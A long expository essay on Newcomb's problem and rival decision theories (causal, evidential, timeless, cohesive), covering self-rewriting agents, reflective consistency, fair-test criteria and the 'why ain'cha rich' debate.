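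The argument also applies to problems that involve no mysterious being. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an artificial agent that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent keeps CDT, it and its copy will both defect and get 1 each. If it rewrites itself before the copying so that it will cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2.

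In another of their cases, a blackmailer who can predict the agent from its source code has a virus that would cost him and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is quite sure the agent would pay. CDT recommends paying once the virus is out. But if the agent can change itself before the blackmailer gets its code, CDT recommends becoming an agent that would refuse, even if that costs money.

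This argument assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about how she reaches her decisions. Yudkowsky recalls that Isaac Asimov said he would take only the box with the thousand dollars in it. A CDT agent with that kind of pride might refuse the rewrite because she values thinking the way she does now more than she values the money. The argument also doesn't establish which procedure she should adopt, only that CDT ranks at least one alternative above itself.

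### Two kinds of consistency

An agent's need to bind itself often suggests that something is wrong with its preferences. Critics of CDT have tried to turn the argument that a CDT agent has reason to rewrite itself into an objection to CDT on this basis. The objection has a weaker and a stronger form, which rest on different notions of consistency.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2021) precisely states dynamic consistency as the principle that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if an agent could rationally settle on it in advance, supposing she were able to and were sure she would follow it. It is implementable if she could rationally do what it says at each point where she has to act. Schwarz expects the two to match only for an agent whose basic desires stay the same, who updates her beliefs properly on new evidence,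 and who knows both of these facts and that she will choose rationally at each point.

The Allais paradox, which Yudkowsky uses as an illustration, shows how a person can lose money when her preferences change predictably. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of gambles is equivalent to a 34% chance of playing the first pair. Suppose somebody rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game continues only if it shows 34 or less. A switch then determines whether the player gets the certain $2,400 or the gamble. A player with both preferences will pay a penny before noon to set the switch to the gamble and, if the game continues, another penny to set it back, so she loses two cents and the switch ends up where it started.

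A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if its user does not wish, by the procedure's own standard, that she had a different one. Yudkowsky doesn't require that she be able to change it, so a two-boxer who looks ahead to Newcomb's problem and wishes she were a one-boxer already violates the condition. Only wishes about the procedure count. A gum-chewer with the dangerous gene may wish she had different genes, but she has no reason to wish she decided differently.

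An agent who is dynamically inconsistent is also reflectively inconsistent, because she wishes her later self would use a decision rule that chose differently. But an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent. If a powerful being rewarded people for a particular way of thinking, she might want to change her decision procedure even if her ranking of the options never changed. Reflective inconsistency is the less formal notion, since Yudkowsky knew of no general method for calculating the expected utility of a decision procedure and could only compare procedures on particular problems.

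The argument for rewriting shows that CDT is reflectively inconsistent when its user expects a Newcomb problem, at least if she cares only about outcomes. It's harder to say whether CDT is also dynamically inconsistent.

### Whether any preference is reversed

Taking one box seems to be a plan that a CDT agent could choose in advance but not carry out. Causal decision theorists reply that her preferences stay the same and only the effect of deciding changes. In the Allais game, by contrast, setting the switch has the same possible results before and after noon, but the player changes her mind about which she prefers.

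Yudkowsky answers that the predictor foresees late decisions as well as early ones. His test for this answer is what agents receive, and it ignores effects. He calls a problem *time-invariant* if an agent who performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome no matter when she decided on it. In such a problem, people who pay to decide early do no better than people who make the same choice at the last second, so he takes willingness to pay as a sign of dynamic inconsistency.

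Causal decision theorists can grant that the predictor is this good, but they will object to judging a decision by comparing different agents. An agent facing the boxes wants to know what she would get from each of her own options, given whatever the opaque box holds. She cannot learn that from the winnings of people who one-boxed last week. Yudkowsky's test depends on the assumption that she can, or at least that their winnings are what matters.

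He does have an argument that CDT's defenders should find uncomfortable, because EDT can make the same excuse in a case where they would not accept it, which he calls Newcomb's Soda. In a blind trial, participants randomly receive one of two sodas, with equal chances. Chocolate Soda produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda a strong desire for vanilla. The desire is entirely subconscious, so a participant can tell which soda she drank only from the ice cream she picks, which blocks the tickle defence. After the trial, everyone who drank Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who ate vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda.

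When an EDT agent stands in front of the ice cream, she calculates:

V(chocolate) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

V(vanilla) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, and she chooses chocolate. But suppose she could bind herself to a flavour before drinking the soda. The soda could not have influenced that decision, so the decision would tell her nothing about which soda she will get:

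V(bind to chocolate) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000

V(bind to vanilla) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 501,000

She would therefore pay up to $1,000 to stop herself from making the choice her own theory will recommend a few minutes later. A CDT agent prefers vanilla at both times, so it has no reason to bind itself.

An EDT agent could deny that she is inconsistent, because choosing vanilla is bad news after she drinks the soda but neutral news before. Yudkowsky thinks this excuse fails, since she gets the same payoff for eating vanilla no matter when she decides to eat it. He argues that if EDT can't appeal to a difference in news, then in fairness CDT can't appeal to a difference in causal relations.

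This persuades only someone who starts out neutral between the theories. A causal decision theorist already thinks that an action's effects are reasons to take it and that the news it brings is not, so she can reject EDT's excuse while keeping her own. Still, the case is useful because it separates two judgments that people often treat as one. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and also chose vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. The sample is small, as he admits, but those three followed neither standard theory. In each problem they chose what they would have wanted to bind themselves to beforehand.

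The causal theorist's reply also doesn't cover every case. Schwarz discusses an example by Arif Ahmed, called Newcomb Insurance, in which the forecast has already been made and settling on a plan early can't affect it. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what she has won, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25. Her total payoffs are:

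| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so once she has decided about the boxes she will bet "accurate". CDT allows her to take one box or two, depending on what she thinks the forecast was. But whatever the forecast was, taking one box and betting "accurate" pays $50 less than taking two and betting "inaccurate", and taking two boxes and betting "accurate" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "inaccurate". If she chose a whole plan at once, CDT would therefore reject both of the plans she can expect to follow when choosing step by step.

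Schwarz doesn't think this is obviously a flaw, because the agent can't directly control her later bet while she is choosing boxes, and so should treat it like somebody else's action. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but that doesn't show that either of them chose badly. This defence is coherent but demanding. The agent has to treat herself a minute later as another player whom she can't count on to cooperate, even though her desires never change and she learns nothing relevant between the two choices.

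### Commit first, then take both

As *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* notes, even causal decision theorists agree that anyone who can commit in advance to taking only one box should do so. In 2004, the philosopher Simon Burgess used this idea in a solution that divides the problem into two stages.

Until the predictor obtains the information it will use, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, so she should commit herself to taking only one box. After that, she should take both. If the predictor scans her brain on Monday and fills the boxes on Wednesday, committing on Tuesday won't affect what it puts in them.

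Burgess supports the advice for the later stage by arguing that the one-boxer's calculation uses evidence she doesn't have while she is deliberating. The one-boxer expects $900,000 from taking one box, but that figure relies on evidence she would have only if she took one box. Whatever evidence she actually has while deliberating, taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff. This argument is close to the CDT calculation with a fixed probability q that the box is full, and a one-boxer will reject it for the same reasons.

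The two pieces of advice are consistent, but no single person can follow both. Anyone who takes both boxes in the later stage never really made the commitment that the earlier stage called for, and a good predictor would have predicted that. The advice to take both is therefore for people who missed their chance to commit. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares the situation with the toxin puzzle and concludes that a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. If Kavka is right that reasons for acting limit what one can intend, an agent who accepts Burgess's advice for the later stage will find the earlier advice hard to follow by willpower alone. Rewriting her procedure avoids this difficulty, because afterwards she no longer accepts the advice to take both.

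### Theories that do not recommend themselves

Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a method for a series of decision problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a decision theory to that choice and see which theory it selects. Some theories select themselves for some series of problems, and others select a rival.

Meacham makes this precise. He defines a decision problem as an agent's current credences (her degrees of belief), her utilities and her available acts. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns one available act to every possible decision problem. For given credences and utilities, a theory is *self-recommending* if the strategies that describe how its followers would behave are among those it ranks highest.

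No sensible decision theory recommends itself to every agent. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better to always bet on heads than to follow any theory that relies on her later beliefs. Or suppose she cares about the happiness of all sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. By her present values, she shouldn't want her future self to maximise utility. Neither case casts doubt on a theory, so Meacham considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep their values and stick to the theory.

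Both standard theories still fail. EDT fails when both boxes are transparent, because its followers take both and usually find only the thousand, while people who take one box whatever they see usually get the million. Meacham uses Satan's apple to show that CDT fails. Eve gets a utility of 1/2 from the first piece, 1/4 from the next and so on, and −10 from expulsion. A CDT agent eats every piece and ends up with −9. If she took only the first hundred pieces, she would stay in the Garden with a utility of almost exactly 1. The example involves no predictor, so predictors who reward people for what they are going to do can't be the only reason CDT fails to recommend itself.

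If Eve could bind herself, CDT would recommend that she stop in time, and the conflict would disappear. Meacham rejects this defence because an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. He compares it with a defence of CDT in the story of a man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death has very probably predicted his choice and will be waiting for him. The defence there is that the man would have an even chance of living if he tossed a coin whose result Death could not foresee, but he has no such coin and still needs advice.

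Meacham grants that a theory is not to blame for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. He then constructs one that does avoid it, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It scores whole strategies from the agent's starting point:

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

Here CS is a comprehensive strategy, the wᵢ are the possible ways the world could be, and iu gives the agent's initial utilities. ic(wᵢ : CS) is her initial credence in wᵢ on the supposition that she follows CS, which can be read evidentially or causally. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and takes the action it specifies for her present situation. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the start, without having to bind herself. This is a form of *updateless choice*, which means choosing and following the policy that was best before one's observations came in.

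### A defect or a fact about some situations

When CDT recommends that an agent rewrite her procedure, it correctly identifies an act with very good effects, and a theory that missed this would give her worse advice. The recommendation alone does not show that CDT refutes itself. Yudkowsky makes a similar concession about maximising expected utility. If a superintelligence threatened to wipe out an agent's species unless she changed her procedure, she should change it, and recommending the change would not be a flaw in her old procedure. One can consistently hold that CDT is the right standard for judging acts and that, by this standard, following CDT is sometimes a bad policy.

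CDT looks worse as a procedure for an agent to run. Soares and Fallenstein ask what an artificial agent should run if it can rewrite itself. Such an agent will abandon CDT as soon as it expects enough to depend on predictions of its behaviour. They attribute this to its *optimization target*, their term for its preferences combined with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. In the copying example, the agent wants the same thing before and after the copy exists. It expects that rewriting itself beforehand would change how both of them play, but once the copy exists, it expects to change only its own move and sees no point in doing so.

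A defender of CDT also cannot blame the failure on forgetfulness, changing values or weak will, because Meacham's restrictions exclude those cases. The failure therefore seems to count against the theory. How much it counts depends on what a self-recommending theory would have to give up, and Meacham acknowledges the drawbacks of his own. In its evidential version, cohesive decision theory tells an agent to take one box even when both are transparent and she can see what they hold. It also tells the alcoholic in his example to go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects she would drink if she went.

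*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests keeping the theory of choice unchanged and treating cooperation with one's past self as a separate consideration. An agent could then agree with CDT about which act has the best effects and still take one box because her past self had good reason to want to be bound to that choice. This may make one-boxing easier to accept, but it doesn't make CDT self-recommending, because an agent who gives weight to her past self's wishes no longer chooses by effects alone.

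## When a predictor's reward is a fair test of rationality

A CDT agent who would pay to become a one-boxer has a good reason to change, but a bribe can also give someone a good reason to change. The agent's reason counts against CDT only if the predictor's money goes to people who choose well. Many defenders of CDT think the million dollars is a kind of bribe, and that a theory isn't discredited when its followers fail to collect it.

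### The taunt about money

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In reply, Gibbard and Harper conceded in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) that one-boxers tend to leave as millionaires and two-boxers don't, though both want the money equally. They concluded that if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, "then irrationality will be richly rewarded".

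The philosopher James Joyce, another defender of CDT, turned this reply into a dialogue in a 1999 book. In his version of the problem, a psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill on Monday as you walk to the bank. The previous Friday, he had predicted whether you would take it and paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse. Irene refuses the bill and gets the million, while Rachel takes it and gets only the thousand.

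When Irene asks why, Rachel answers that she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. She knew this, so she had good reason to think that the million wasn't in her account and that $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who would refuse the $1,000, and Rachel says she does. Irene thinks Rachel has conceded. Rachel explains that she envies Irene's options but still thinks Irene chose badly.

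Yudkowsky replies that Rachel's wish is strangely unspecific. She wishes only that she were someone who would refuse, for whatever reason, not that she had Irene's genes or way of reasoning. An inheritance is different, because nobody gets one by being disposed to make a particular choice. Still, he accepts that an agent can sometimes wish she decided differently without having decided badly, so he needs a way to tell when such a wish counts against her decision.

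### The Alphabetical Box

His example of a harmless wish is a problem he calls the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she picks the box that comes first in the alphabet, and picks it for that reason. Taking box A to save the child would fail, because the superintelligence reads the parent's thoughts and would see her weighing consequences.

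A human parent might be unable to change their decision procedure, but an artificial agent with access to its own source code could add an exception telling it to take the alphabetically first of two labelled boxes, without calculating anything, between 7 and 8 a.m. on a certain date. If the agent cares enough about the child, adding the exception maximises its expected utility. In a gentler version, box A is opaque and holds a million dollars only if a predictor expects the agent to choose alphabetically.

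People who choose alphabetically do reliably better in this problem than people who weigh consequences, and everyone can see this in advance. Their success doesn't show that the alphabet is a good guide to choosing, and to this extent Gibbard and Harper are right.

A loss can be regular and foreseen without being the fault of the agent's choice. A gum-chewer who carries the abscess gene can foresee that she will do worse than most people who abstain, but the gene causes this, not her choice. Yudkowsky instead asks what the reward depends on. Suppose a predictor hates the followers of some theory Q, which recommends one-boxing. At 7 a.m. it inspects each agent, leaves the opaque box empty for Q's followers and fills it for everyone else. Following Q is then unlucky, and everyone, including Q's followers, might as well take both boxes, since their choice doesn't affect whether they get the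 million.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no such hatred. It would give the million even to someone who took one box only because "one" comes before "two" in the dictionary.

### Action-determined and decision-determined problems

To make this precise, Yudkowsky classifies problems by their mechanism, the procedure that determines what each agent receives. In an *action-determined* problem, the mechanism uses nothing about the agent except acts she has already performed. In a *decision-determined* problem, it uses nothing about her except her disposition, which it may use before she acts. Her genes, her name and the way she reaches her choice make no difference.

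Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because we can replace "what the agent did" with "what the agent is disposed to do there", but the reverse doesn't hold.

A record of past payoffs can't show which kind of problem an agent faces. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone sick for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype sick for a month and people with another sick for a day. If only people with the first genotype have ever tried B, it will seem to make everyone sick for a month. But the outcome depends on genotype as well as choice, and someone who knows she has the second genotype would be foolish to take A.

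The test sorts the cases as follows:

| Problem | What the mechanism uses | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | How the agent would choose | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with Nozick's rule about chance | How she would choose, and whether she would choose at random | No | No |
| Alphabetical Box | Which box she takes, and how she reasons | No | No |
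| Hitchhiker, perfect driver | Whether she would pay | No | Yes |
| Hitchhiker, ordinary driver | Whether she would pay, and how her face and voice behave | No | No |
| Hitchhiker, driver who goes only by reputation | What she did on earlier occasions | Yes | Yes |

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition affects the outcome twice. At 7 a.m. the predictor fills the opaque box if she is the sort of person who will take one box, and at 8 a.m. she takes one or both. The first step depends on a choice she hasn't made yet, so the problem isn't action-determined. Neither step depends on anything else about her, so the problem is decision-determined. This remains true if the predictor is right only nine times in ten, as long as the odds are the same for everyone with the same disposition.

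Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem is not a fair test because his predictor withholds the million from anyone it expects to choose at random. An agent who takes one box because of a coin flip gets nothing, while one who reasons her way to the same act gets a million. Yudkowsky repairs this by assuming that the agent has no coin, or that the predictor can foresee how it will land. The Alphabetical Box is unfair for a similar reason. Two parents could both take box A, but only the one who chose it by alphabetical order would keep her daughter.

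The hitchhiker problem is harder to classify. It is decision-determined if the driver perfectly detects whether the traveller would pay and cares about nothing else. But Yudkowsky's wording, read strictly, allows the mechanism to use only decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point, and a traveller left in the desert never faces the decision to pay at the cash machine. To include this case, the definition has to cover what an agent *would* choose as well as what she will choose.

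Real drivers have to judge travellers by their blushes and tones of voice. Some people blush more easily than others, and some are wrongly sure that they will pay. The traveller's disposition then affects whether the driver rescues her, but so do other things about her. Yudkowsky calls this "decision-contamination". If the driver ignores her face and looks up only how she treated earlier drivers, the problem becomes action-determined. A CDT agent may then pay the $100 to get rides in the future.

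### Which kind is fair

No procedure outperforms CDT on action-determined problems. A defender of CDT can therefore propose that only these are fair, since in them an agent is responsible for what she has done and not for what somebody expects her to do. Yudkowsky finds "a scent of justice" in this. He also offers a stronger version of the objection on his opponents' behalf, which is that the purpose of deciding is to bring about good effects by acting, and that a problem that also rewards the process of deciding is no better than one that pays people to believe the sky is green.

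He answers with the example of the driver in the desert, who only wants to know which travellers will pay and has no opinion about rationality. The driver tries to tell them apart as he would two kinds of box. This situation arises whenever people act on guesses about one another, and nobody designed it to embarrass causal reasoners.

Yudkowsky adds that the guesses needn't be good. He argues that if other people's treatment of an agent depends on her disposition even to a degree of 0.0001, CDT gets the value of her options slightly wrong. That error could change her choice when her options are continuous, such as how much money to put into each of several plans.

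The driver's example shows that rewards for dispositions are ordinary and need not come from prejudice, but not that a person who misses such a reward has reasoned badly. Rachel could say to the driver everything she says to Irene. Yudkowsky concedes that he can't claim to have shown CDT to be irrational, only that its followers would wish to decide differently in a class of problems that includes real ones.

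### Gloria and Reena

Yudkowsky invents an agent called Gloria to show what other agents would wish to be. She knows the mechanism of whatever decision-determined problem she faces. She works out which disposition has the highest expected payoff and acts as someone with that disposition would. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box, as an EDT agent would. Unlike an EDT agent, she still takes only one box when both are transparent, and leaves the thousand dollars.

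Gibbard and Harper thought this choice was absurd, and they used it against the taunt about money. In their story, a million people have played with the contents of the first box in view. One per cent found a million dollars, and only 100 of those 10,000 people also took the thousand. The others explain that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of person who would take it. Both standard theories say that leaving the thousand was a mistake. Gibbard and Harper concluded that an argument from riches must be bad if it would justify that choice.

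Yudkowsky objects that his critics are judging a new theory by how closely its choices match those of the old ones. Anyone who judged theories this way could never find a reason to adopt a new one. This is a fair reply to an appeal to CDT or EDT, but it is less convincing against the simple argument that a person who sees both sums can take the thousand without losing any of the million.

A CDT agent who has warning of a Newcomb problem and can bind herself does exactly as well as Gloria. Without warning, Gloria does better, because she can work out her choice on the spot and an accurate predictor will have foreseen it. Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent named Randy urging Gloria to take both boxes and be a thousand dollars richer. Gloria need not believe that her act somehow fills the box, as Randy assumes she does when she refuses. She could be a short computer program that reads a description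 of the problem and picks the disposition with the highest payoff.

Reena is a CDT agent who can make resolutions and keep them. Yudkowsky argues that she would turn herself into Gloria:

1. Reena learns that she will face a decision-determined problem, but not which one. She can't resolve to perform a particular act, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in her place.
2. She realises that such problems might also catch her without warning. She therefore extends the resolution to every problem she ever meets that is decision-determined but not action-determined.
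3. On action-determined problems, Gloria and a CDT agent already choose alike.
4. No decision-determined problem is left on which Reena and Gloria would choose differently.

CDT recommends these resolutions for the same reason it recommends rewriting oneself before a forecast. The argument therefore assumes that every prediction that matters is still to come, since a resolution made today can't affect a forecast made last week. Gloria's range is also narrow, because Yudkowsky defines her only for problems that are entirely decision-determined and that she fully understands. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is his attempt at a general theory that agrees with her on those problems.

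### Problems that timeless agents lose

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, uses the taunt about money against TDT. It begins with a plainly unfair case, in which the predictor empties the opaque box whenever it detects an agent running TDT. It then offers problems that seem to pass Yudkowsky's test.

In the first of these, the predictor announces that before the agent came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. The transparent box holds $1,000 in either case.

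A TDT agent chooses as if she were deciding the output of her computation everywhere it is run, including in the simulation. She reasons that the simulated agent made the same choice she will make, so she will get $1,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes only one. She therefore takes one box and gets the million.

CDT and EDT agents can follow this reasoning too. They infer that the simulated agent took one box and that the opaque box is therefore full, so they take both boxes and each get $1,001,000. That is only $1,000 more than a TDT agent gets, but the transparent box could hold up to $1,000,000, in which case they would get up to twice as much as a TDT agent.

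The gap is wider in a second problem. There are ten boxes, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the one that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to pick, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. The best a TDT agent can do is pick each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the money goes in box 1 and she has a 10% chance of finding it. Any other agent can work this out and pick box 1.

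One reply in the comments is that these problems depend on a particular theory without naming it openly. An agent who runs a trivially altered version of TDT and knows that she isn't the agent the predictor simulated can take both boxes in the first problem and get $1,001,000. The TDT agent therefore gets $1,000 less because the predictor chose to simulate her, and a problem-setter could do the same to the followers of any theory. The TDT agent also lacks the other agents' knowledge that they are not in the simulation.

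Yudkowsky's definition doesn't clearly include or exclude the first problem. The answer depends on what a TDT agent would get by taking both boxes. If we let the simulated choice vary with hers, she would get $1,000, while a CDT agent who takes both gets $1,001,000. The same choice then pays different agents differently, so the problem is not decision-determined. A causal decision theorist, however, will keep the simulated choice fixed because it is already in the past. The TDT agent would then also get $1,001,000, and the problem meets the definition. To apply the test, we therefore first have to decide how to work out what an agent would have got by choosing otherwise, and the theories disagree about how to do that.

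According to the post itself, anyone who accuses this predictor of rewarding an inferior theory is repeating what CDT's defenders say about Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent can give nearly the same speech as Rachel and say that, given what she is, she could never have got more than a million. The TDT agent's defenders can argue that the cases differ because Newcomb's predictor would reward a CDT agent who took one box for any reason, while the TDT agent thinks no choice available to her would get her $1,001,000. But Rachel also thinks that no choice available to her would have got her the million.

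Another commenter describes a version that treats the two theories alike. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The CDT agent takes both and the TDT agent takes one, so the box is full half the time. TDT agents average $500,000 and CDT agents average $501,000. (The comment puts the second figure at $500,500, which is a slip.)

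CDT agents come out ahead here, but a TDT agent would be foolish to copy them. If both kinds of agent took both boxes, the opaque box would always be empty and everyone would get $1,000. Each kind averages $499,000 more if its own members take one box than if they take both, whatever the other kind does. CDT agents are richer only because they benefit from TDT agents' one-boxing without one-boxing themselves. So even someone convinced that one-boxing is right should hesitate to conclude that the richest agents chose best.

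### Testing theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, offers the most careful defence of judging theories by how well their followers do. He suggests that decision theorists should work like pharmaceutical researchers, changing one thing and observing the effect on another, but in imaginary experiments. Newcomb's problem allows two such experiments. One varies the act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction. Taking both boxes then always yields $1,000 more. The other varies the subjects' decision theory and lets the predictions change with it. Followers of theories that recommend one-boxing then tend to get $1,000,000, and the rest tend to get $1,000.

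Both experiments measure causal effects, so in Greene's view one-boxers and two-boxers can agree that causes are what matter and still disagree about whether to test acts or theories. He prefers to test theories because false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can keep people from their goals, and it would be odd if rationality were another obstacle. If we equalise everything else, the people who do best ought to be the rational ones.

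His standard also gives the usual answer to the chewing gum problem, which he discusses in a version about smoking. Neither smoking nor the theory a person follows affects who has the dangerous condition, so followers of a theory that recommends abstaining lose the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing.

Greene's own rule is that a test is fair only if the conditions for reward make no essential mention of the theory the agent uses. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, this would be no evidence against CDT, just as a flu treatment isn't discredited when somebody poisons all the patients who take it. Newcomb's problem passes because the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, whatever theory the agent follows. For the same reason, Greene rejects the claim that the predictor rewards people *for* irrationality. He advises defenders of CDT to say instead that the rewarded act is irrational,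 and to accept that rational agents end up poorer.

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have influenced it. Greene says an experiment on such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. So his argument for one-boxing, like Reena's resolution, depends on when the prediction is made. He also suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

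Causal decision theorists reply that this compares people who had different options. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but that is no evidence about which theory is correct. Similarly, most one-boxers find a full box and choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers choose between nothing and $1,000. The two-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) ends up arguing that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, not the wealth they have. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever was already there.

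Greene could object that the dinner is an unfair test by his rule, because the host looks at guests' theories, whereas the predictor looks only at what people will choose. That difference is real, but it doesn't answer the main point that some people have much better options than others by the time anyone chooses.

Weatherson (2024) raises another objection to the comparison in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*. He says that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases in which followers of one do better on average than followers of the other. He describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

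Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, defended taking both boxes. He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". But he concluded that one-boxers didn't have to accept this description, because no predictor could leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If taking one box is irrational by that standard, the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, which makes one-boxing good news and therefore rational for EDT. If taking both boxes is irrational, the predictor rewards that, and it becomes rational too. If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never leaves a million, and then taking both boxes is better by $1,000, so EDT isn't indifferent. Lewis called the dispute a standoff because each side is consistent in its view of whether the one-boxers' millions matter.

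His argument protects EDT only at the moment of choice. With transparent boxes, an EDT agent can foresee that she will probably get only the thousand. As Greene points out, followers of another theory could then ask her why she isn't rich, and she would have to answer much as Rachel does.

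## What timeless decision theory computes

When an agent considers what would happen if she chose differently, she must decide what else to imagine changing. Under EDT, she imagines changes in everything her choice is evidence about, including the gene in the chewing-gum case. Under CDT, she imagines changes only in what her choice causes, so the forecast in Newcomb's problem stays the same. Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory so that the agent would imagine a different forecast but the same gene. A TDT agent imagines that the calculation that produces her choice has a different result wherever anyone carries it out.

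### Two calculators and one product

Yudkowsky starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has checked every transistor and knows that both machines work. She hasn't worked out the product, but a reliable source has told her that it is either 669,186 or 669,168. For each machine, she gives each number a probability of 50%. But she is practically certain that Mongolia won't show the first number while Neptune shows the second, an outcome that would have a probability of 25% if the two results were independent.

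An ordinary causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, can't represent this certainty. The two machines may have come from the same factory, which would explain why they resemble each other. But once she has inspected both, knowing about the factory adds nothing, and the diagram treats the displays as independent, like the rolls of two dice. This is wrong because she knows all the physical facts and lacks only the result of a calculation, which is the same for both machines. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) works out the probabilities for a similar pair of machines, one Mayan and one Chinese. On the ordinary diagram, an odd third digit on one machine still leaves a 50% chance of an even third digit on the other.

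Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display, so that an observer who sees one display knows what the other shows. The arrows describe the observer's uncertainty, which behaves much as it would if the product were a common cause of the displays, although the product doesn't physically act on the machines.

The node has to stand for a *computation* rather than an *algorithm*. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its output depends on the numbers one feeds in. The computation 678 × 987 includes its inputs, so it has the same output wherever anyone runs it.

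### The procedure

An agent's way of choosing, applied to one particular problem with her particular beliefs and aims, is also a computation. TDT gives its output a node, here called C. The agent then takes these steps:

1. She draws a causal diagram of her situation, as a CDT agent would.
2. She adds C to it.
3. She draws an arrow from C to her own act, and to anything else that runs the same computation or reliably forecasts its output.
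4. For each option, she supposes that C has that output. She recomputes everything that depends on C and leaves the rest as it was.
5. She returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky describes the procedure in words and postpones a formal version. Altair states it by treating C as the decision node and then doing what CDT does. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, all three theories have the same form:

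EDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | act = a) × u(o)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(o | do(act = a)) × u(o)

TDT: T(a) = Σ P(o | do(C = a)) × u(o)

Here a is the option under evaluation, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and u(o) is how good each outcome is for the agent. The expression do(X = a) means that she sets X to a, ignores whatever would normally determine X, and recomputes only the variables that X affects. CDT applies this operation to her physical act, and TDT applies it to the output of her computation.

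### Newcomb's problem

To make the predictor's method explicit, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, whose mind runs on hardware that others can copy. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy, puts the copy through the problem and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. Two chains of arrows start from C:

C → the copy's choice → contents of the opaque box → payoff

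C → Andy's own choice → payoff

If C is "one box", the copy takes one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box, and Andy takes it. If C is "both", the copy takes both, the predictor leaves the box empty, and Andy gets $1,000. The computation therefore returns "one box", both in the copy at 7 a.m. and in Andy at 8 a.m.

When comparing her options, a CDT agent in Andy's place would vary only her own choice at 8 a.m. She would imagine taking one box after her copy had taken both, although she and the copy run the same computation. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 equals one number in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

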